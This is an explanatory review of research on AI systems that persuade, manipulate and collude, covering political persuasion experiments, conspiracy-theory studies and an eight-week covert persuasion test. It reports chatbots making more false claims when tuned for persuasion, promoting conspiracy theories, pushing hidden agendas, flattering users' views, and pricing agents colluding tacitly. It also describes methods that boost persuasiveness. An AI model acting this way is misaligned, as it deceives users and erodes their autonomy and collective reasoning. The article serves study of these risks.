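# Social machines: AI systems that persuade, compete and cooperate, and their risks to human autonomy and collective reasoning

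## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and collective reasoning

AI systems now argue about politics, give advice, draft compromises, set prices against competitors and negotiate on their owners' behalf, all of which only people did until recently. Researchers in political science, economics, philosophy and computer science study how this affects a person's ability to judge for themselves and a group's ability to reach sound conclusions. These researchers use words such as "persuasion" and "manipulation" in several incompatible senses, so the words need careful definition.

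Three cases show the range of these systems. In the first, a British adult states how far they agree with a policy, then spends about nine minutes discussing it by text with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 91,000 such conversations on 707 political issues. In the second, a simplified example, two shops sell the same product, and each leaves its pricing to software that learns from past sales. Each program tries cutting its price, but the other matches every cut, and eventually both stop. Prices stay high although the owners have never spoken. In the third, the members of a divided group write down their opinions in private, and a system drafts a statement that as many of them as possible would endorse. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield,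 Argyle and colleagues) describes an experiment of this kind in which participants preferred the system's drafts to ones that people had written.

In each case, software does work that a canvasser, a shopkeeper or the chair of a meeting used to do. Its effect also depends on how others respond, so nobody can determine that effect by examining the software alone. An argument, a price or a draft statement may look unobjectionable by itself.

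### Social machines, language models and agents

A social machine here means an AI system that takes part in social interaction by persuading, advising, mediating, bargaining or competing. The term predates this technology and was used in 1999 by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, for arrangements on the Web in which people do the creative work and a computer handles the administration. *From the Semantic Web to social machines* (Hendler and Berners-Lee, 2009) gives the example of Wikipedia, where software runs the pages and a community controls their quality.

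In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) define a social machine as a machine some of whose components are human beings. The term then covers a whole platform, such as a video site together with its viewers. Each viewer looks for something to watch, the viewers' choices supply the data for the recommendations, and the whole system pursues an aim, such as advertising revenue, that no viewer controls. The narrower sense of the term covers only the AI system, not the people who deal with it. Their point that the system's goal can differ from those people's goals, and that effects such as price inflation can emerge without anyone having chosen them, also applies to the narrower sense.

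Many social machines contain a large language model (LLM), a system that developers train to produce text. The training text usually contains hundreds of billions of words or more, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Post-training is further training that shapes how the finished model behaves, for example to make it more polite or more persuasive. A prompt is an instruction in ordinary words that steers the model without any new training.

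An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as setting prices or posting messages, rather than only answering questions. Cristianini and colleagues define the word more broadly, as any system that can choose between ways of acting on its environment, including animals and organisations. Agents are often built around an LLM, but a pricing agent may contain no language model.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

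To find out whether a conversation changes minds, researchers have to know what people would have thought without it. They therefore randomly assign participants either to a treatment group, which talks with the persuasive chatbot, or to a control group, which does something comparable but unrelated to the issue. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which reports experiments on whether chatbots can get people to sign real petitions, the control group used the same interface to discuss a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average outcome minus the control group's.

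Suppose that 200 people, split evenly into a treatment group and a control group, rate their support for a rent cap from 0 to 100, and that both groups average 48 at the start. Afterwards the treatment group averages 58 and the control group averages 50, so the persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. The treatment group rose by 10, but 2 of those points would probably have come anyway, perhaps because people answer differently when they see a question for the second time. The average effect would be the same whether the chatbot shifted everyone in the treatment group by 8 points, or one person in four by 32 and the rest not at all.

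Other studies give the effect in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. But the figure depends partly on how divided the participants were. Among people who already largely agree, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same 8 points would be 0.8 standard deviations.

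Percentage points can also mislead, because some researchers use them for a position on a scale and others for a share of people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of one conversation in three ways. The chatbot argued overtly against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, which was 0.49 of a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points if that scale is converted to run from 0 to 100. The researchers also treated one of their three questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot, counting support as a vote for and a neutral or opposed answer as a vote against. Measured this way, the shift was 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that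 fit the data) of 16.9 to 24.9. The 12 and the 21 come from the same conversations. A moderate movement along a scale can switch many people's votes if they start close to the cutoff between no and yes.

All of these figures apply only when the conversation takes place. Researchers ensure that it does in a survey experiment, but in ordinary life a person may never raise the subject.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

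A persuasive effect measured in this way combines the effects of good arguments and unfair tactics. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate them. Its broadest category is influence, which includes coercion (threats and other irresistible incentives), exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It is rational persuasion if it works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation if it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, or inducing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. A companion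 app that plays on a user's loneliness to sell a subscription could manipulate the user without deceiving them.

People usually reserve "manipulate" for someone who intends to do it, and philosophers dispute whether an LLM can intend anything. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, avoid the problem by defining AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not intend to convince anyone of that. Jones and Bergen also define deception without requiring intent, but they use a separate term, strategic deception, for a system that can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. Researchers can test for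 this by changing the rewards and checking whether the answers change.

Rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to tell apart in theory than in a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of facts. A chatbot can list nine true points in favour of a policy and omit the strongest point against it without stating anything false.

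El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm by where it arises. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from influence that bypasses the person's judgement, even if the outcome is good. On their account, manipulation involves process harm and rational persuasion does not, though rational persuasion can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone may have excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Outcome harm also varies between people: advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. An experiment that records only a shift in attitude detects neither kind of harm, because a shift of 8 points could result from a fair argument for a true conclusion or a manipulative argument for a false one.

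### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving makes Tonya feel guilty for preferring her own plan to what he wants her to do. Philosophers disagree about whether a guilt trip like this is manipulation if Tonya knows exactly what he is doing.

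Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits much of what worries people about AI. In the petition experiments, the researchers instructed the LLM not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, which is usually open. But most people would call a guilt trip manipulative even when its target can see what is happening, and Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, treats guilt trips as a counterexample to the definition.

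A second group of philosophers holds that manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this view covers subliminal messages and hypnosis (if they worked as films portray them) but not the guilt trip, because Tonya weighs her guilt when she decides. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence, includes the guilt trip. But it also includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing well for a job interview, and hardly anyone regards either as manipulation.

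According to a third account, a manipulator induces a faulty mental state: a false belief, attention to something irrelevant, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. On this account, Irving manipulates Tonya if her guilt is undeserved or excessive, but if her plan is seriously wrong, he may only be making her feel what she ought to feel. This account draws a finer distinction than the other two, but it depends on a standard for which emotions are fitting, and people dispute that standard in the political and moral arguments where manipulation matters most. It also does not easily cover nagging, since a parent who gives in to a teenager's tenth request for a new phone need not have acquired a false belief or misplaced emotion. Some philosophers therefore count non-coercive pressure as a further form of manipulation, and a few doubt that any single definition will cover every case.

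Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that the manipulator disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons to the person being influenced. This fits some AI systems rather well. A developer who trains a chatbot only on how much it changes people's attitudes, and never checks whether its arguments are good, is careless in this sense even without intending to trick anyone.

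El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is the most practical of these for judging experiments, because a researcher can search a transcript for false claims and appeals to known biases. Like the third account, it has the weakness that someone must still decide which appeals to emotion are legitimate.

### Autonomy and what a group needs in order to reason well

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices for reasons they can examine and accept as their own. It is compatible with being influenced, since people learn most of what they know from others. Jones and Bergen, following Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the person influenced experiences it. After rational persuasion, a person understands how and why their belief changed, and endorses the new one. Someone who discovers that they have been manipulated feels "played".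 Manipulation does not always reduce autonomy, however. In a variant of the earlier example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He has arguably supported her autonomy, though honest means would have been better.

Collective reasoning is how a group pools information, tests arguments and reaches a judgement or decision. It can fail even when every member's autonomy is intact. For example, suppose a thousand voters ask the same chatbot the same question, and each accepts its answer after examining the reasons for it. Nobody has manipulated them, but the whole group now shares any flaw in the answer that they all missed.

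Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes a democratic ideal in which voters and policymakers weigh the evidence for a range of views and change their opinions in response to better arguments. Argyle adds that this works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A group therefore first needs accurate information, because careful discussion of false premises mostly leads people to be confident in wrong conclusions.

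The group's members also need some independence from one another. The jury theorem shows that a majority vote in a large group can be far more reliable than any single voter, but only if the voters do not all make the same mistakes. People become less independent when they copy one source or misjudge what others think. Burtell and Woodside note that people tend to conform to those around them, so a false impression of how popular an idea is can change their own view of it.

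Members also need to hear objections, or the group may have accurate information but never test the conclusions it draws from it. Chatbots can help by supplying counterarguments on request. But Summerfield and colleagues report that LLMs tend to express views the user may share, even untrue ones, because the people who rate replies during training tend to reward replies that echo their own views.

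Finally, the group must be able to revise its conclusions. For that, its members must be able to see what a conclusion is based on, and someone must have the right to reopen it.

These requirements partly conflict. People who listen to one another's objections become less independent, so a group needs some independence but not as much as possible. The requirements also apply unevenly to the three opening cases. The pricing agents persuade nobody, and the buyer who overpays may have reasoned well, but the sellers are no longer independent of one another, and their separate decisions were supposed to keep prices down.

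The list leaves out agreement because a group can reason well and stay divided, or agree because everyone has heard the same error. In the experiment with drafted statements, participants endorsed the system's drafts and moved towards a common side of the argument, but neither result shows that they reasoned better. Summerfield and colleagues warn that an LLM's summary may leave out essential details or distort what people meant. A member who never compares the draft with the original opinions cannot notice these errors.

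## How chatbots change minds in a single conversation

Chatbots that change people's minds usually do so by making many relevant factual claims in a short time. The number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation is called claim density. In the largest experiments, claim density mattered more than the tactics people tend to fear, such as tailoring each message to its reader, and the claims did not have to be true to persuade people.

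### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments that ran between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, tested 19 LLMs and checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. An LLM with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores closely matched those that professional fact-checkers gave to a sample.

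Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared four ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. The most obvious is to use a bigger model. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model brought a gain of 1.6 points. Among the leading commercial models, though, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed two models that are probably much larger, and it beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points. The two versions are probably the same size, so the researchers attributed that difference to post-training.

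Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models themselves. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment produced no significant gain. They had more success with a reward model, a second LLM trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. Open-source models had shifted opinions by 7.3 points on average, and this method added 2.3. Their preprint reports that it lifted one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many small models can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot this way. Commercial models, which had already been through their developers' post-training, gained only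 0.6 points. The largest gain from post-training in any comparison was 51%.

The third method was prompting, in which the researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The most basic, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced an average effect of 8.3 points. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. Two techniques that human campaigners value did worse than the basic instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

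Finally, personalisation added very little. The researchers gave models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. So most people respond to the same arguments in much the same way, at least on the political issues in these experiments.

Successful methods tended to increase the number of claims a chatbot made per conversation. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested. The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole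 mechanism, because the reward model added only about one claim per conversation to the open-source models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about a seventh of their 2.3-point gain. The rest may have come from better choices of what to say.

### Why the most persuasive settings were less accurate

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one.

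To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be, Hackenburg and colleagues looked at the best combination of model, instruction, post-training and personalisation. It shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. The chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. In an average condition it made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person who talked to the strongest version therefore read about seven false claims and sixteen true ones, compared with about one false claim and five true ones in an average condition.

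The false claims do not appear to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims also had no added effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of pushing chatbots to make many claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot eventually runs out of accurate evidence and "has to start grasping at straws". His explanation fits the data, but no experiment has tested it directly.

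The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is also not inevitable. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. Accuracy fell when the researchers selected for persuasion alone, as a campaign in a close election presumably would.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

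Opinions on policy may be easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate. In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Rand and others on voters in three national elections. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the chatbot had instructions to be respectful and factual.

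The American experiment involved 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, although Czarnek gives the figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

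Nobody has established why the effect was so much smaller in the United States. It may be because Americans had little left to learn about Trump and Harris. Earlier research on human campaigns found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. The largest shift came on a less familiar question, a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs.

When the researchers forbade the chatbot to use facts, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that argued for their opponents. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that this happened even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Two campaigns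 could therefore give the same model the same instructions to be truthful and still mislead voters to different degrees.

A later pair of experiments casts doubt on how widely the finding about facts applies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans, using the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which was to concentrate on facts. Overall, it worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It helped Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok, but nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11, measured in shares of people rather than points on a scale. When Chen and colleagues had an LLM rate 4,790 of the conversations, the use of explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Urging people to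 do something, such as call their representative, had the strongest association.

Chen and colleagues suggest that forbidding a chatbot to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. If so, the Canadian and Polish results overstate the importance of facts. Their own ratings are also limited, because they scored how prominent sources and numbers were from 1 to 5 and did not count claims. Newer models may also make many claims without being told to. In the second experiment, the chatbots typically wrote 757 words, while the participant wrote 68.

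Chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

### AI against expert human persuaders

For years, AI systems were about as persuasive as people. Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) covered 121 experiments. As *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises it, AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing people's intentions. Most of that evidence predates today's chatbots.

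Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who had proven skill at persuasion and a strong reason to win. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. In the experiments on attitudes, each person discussed one of 10 British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, and the AI was always instructed to use facts and evidence.

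The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader. The first were ordinary members of an online survey panel. The second were the best of such people, whom the researchers found by running a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The third were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. The fourth were 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The ordinary panel members could earn a £10 bonus, and everyone else competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

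| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill mattered, since the debaters' effect was nearly twice that of random laypeople, but no group's effect was close to the AI's. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none was higher than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

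These results apply to text conversations between strangers. A friend, doctor or politician whom the listener already trusts might be more persuasive, and so might a canvasser at the door. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone submitting AI-written text, so debaters could not paste in arguments they had prepared.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters had an obvious disadvantage because they took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

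Forty-three of the debaters first returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, using a tool that let them talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

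The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The underlying models and the instruction to persuade were unchanged, so the AI's earlier lead depended on how much it could write and how quickly.

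Slowing the AI also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings suggest the claims were what mattered. Their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

The same pattern appeared across humans and AI together. The experiments with laypeople and debaters had 13 conditions, counting each human group and AI model separately, and Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average effect in each against its average number of claims. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The claims were on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 went with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers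 detected no difference in effect between human and AI persuaders.

The R² of 0.89 does not show how well claims predict whether a particular person will change their mind, because each of the 13 points is an average over many conversations, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. It is also an association, since the researchers randomly varied the speed and length of the AI's messages but did not vary the number of claims on its own. When they analysed words and claims together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which is some evidence against the idea that people just give in to long messages.

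### From opinions to donations

A person's attitude can shift by 10 points on a scale without the person acting on it. The earlier experiments on petitions found that chatbots' effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations were relatively poor at producing political action. So the researchers ran another experiment with real money.

In one experiment, researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked either with one of 18 of the firm's canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded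 somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

People easily part with a pound they receive unexpectedly during a survey, so the experiment doesn't show how well an AI could persuade them to make a monthly payment or vote a certain way. But it does rule out the explanation that people merely ticked a different box to please the chatbot, because they gave up money.

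### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions 5 to 10 months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

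In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after the same interval for the American voters. After a median of 10 months, the share was about 14%. These figures come from different studies of different models, so they don't show how a single effect declines over time, but they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

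Some of the persuasive effect may start to fade during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to state their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs considerably early on, then partly reverted. The analysis covered only 84 people.

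An effect that lasts only a week can still matter if the conversation takes place just before an election, but it would hardly change a country's views on immigration over ten years. Repeated conversations might renew the effect, though in an eight-week field experiment they did little to change political views in ordinary use.

### Whether people are judging for themselves

These findings seem reassuring for autonomy at first. Chatbots persuade mostly by offering relevant claims, which is close to the definition of rational persuasion, and techniques that appeal to emotion or identity worked less well. Ethan Porter, who studies democracy and misinformation at George Washington University, told Scientific American that the results contradict the pessimistic view that people reject facts that conflict with their beliefs.

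Rational persuasion requires that a person can inspect the reasons and reject the bad ones, and participants were very poor at this. In the experiments against expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

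This is not surprising given the pace. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and in that time people also had to write their replies. They could have looked up any one claim on the screen, but hardly anyone could have looked up all of them. They could also have checked afterwards, but only if they had some reason to be suspicious.

Whether autonomy suffers also depends on why a large number of claims persuades people, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. In both cases people are responding to reasons, and the only worry is whether those reasons are true. But readers may instead take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without considering any of them closely. A chatbot that exploited this shortcut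 would come close to manipulation even if every claim were true. The follow-up gives some evidence against the shortcut explanation, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of the slower human persuaders.

Political advertisements and canvassers also leave out inconvenient facts, and some of the AI models in these experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. A voter who hears from an accurate chatbot instead of reading a misleading leaflet is better off. But voters cannot tell from the conversation whether a chatbot is accurate, so the people who build and instruct it have to protect them.

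### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a useful test because most of them are false, so people who come to doubt one have usually moved closer to the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand found that a short conversation with an LLM could reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the reduction lasted for at least two months. Later versions of the experiment showed that the effect came mainly from facts and evidence. The conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines.

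A limitation of testing well-known theories is that their rebuttals are also well known and appear in an LLM's training data. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, therefore tested chatbot conversations within days of two events, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points compared with a control group. It also fell by about 6 points compared with people who had only read a list of the known facts.

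After the attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and pointing out that missing information does not prove a plot. This suggests a chatbot can shift beliefs even when it has few facts to offer, though it shifted them less here than in experiments on older conspiracy theories. The longer-term results were mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second one two months later, but people who had discussed Kirk were no less suspicious about a mass shooting in Michigan.

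Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an LLM argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger.

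Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to change belief by 40 points or more. And when misled participants learned in a second conversation what had been false, their belief fell below its starting level. But such a correction requires someone who knows about the deception, and outside an experiment there may be no one who does.

Safeguards in the model itself can work even if no one discovers that a chatbot is misleading people. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds and left it about as good at arguing against them. Under this instruction, only 6% of the claims it made for the theories were clearly false, but belief still rose by 4.6 points, probably in part because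 a chatbot can choose true facts that point to a false conclusion.

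## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

A chatbot that shifts opinions by 10 points in an experiment may barely change a country's opinions, because most people never have the conversation. Outside an experiment, someone first has to get people to talk to the chatbot. Those people then have to stay long enough to take in its arguments and keep their new opinion until it matters, such as on election day.

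A rough formula combines these conditions:

average change in a population = exposure × effect × persistence

Exposure is the share of the population that has the conversation, effect is their average shift immediately afterwards, and persistence is the share of that shift that remains later. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, and 1% of them have a conversation that shifts their views by 10 points on average. If 40% of the shift remains on election day, the average change among the million is 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 points.

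The formula works only if all three numbers apply to the same people and the same kind of conversation. An effect measured on paid volunteers may overstate the effect on people who answer an unexpected text, and the effect of a 14-minute debate is weak evidence of how much a passing remark persuades.

Millions of people already talk to popular chatbots, but the companies that run them may still have few chances to persuade users about a chosen subject without being noticed. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the common fear that a company could change its chatbot's instructions or training to steer what users believe. People noticed Grok's remarks because they were so out of place. A more careful company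 would have to wait until its chosen subject came up naturally, which might not happen often.

### An eight-week test of covert persuasion

To find out, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice input and a phone version. It ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip.

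The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the service with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the service without that instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

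The hidden instruction told the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income when a conversation turned to subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to the service's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. This raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the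 covert group's conversations.

By the end, the covert group had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. Counted as votes, the shift was 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single overt conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as large.

### Why the covert effect was so small

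The figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone in the covert group, including the 40% who never encountered the subject. If the chatbot affected only the other 60%, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057. The researchers' estimate is higher, at 0.068, because they counted only people for whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. Both figures are less than a fifth of 0.36.

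Low exposure therefore explains only a small part of the gap, most of which arose after the message had reached people. If every exposed person had moved by 0.36, the average for the whole group would have been 0.60 × 0.36 = 0.216, more than six times the actual result.

One likely reason is that the message was short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. That leaves little room for the long series of factual claims that seems to make chatbots persuasive in experiments.

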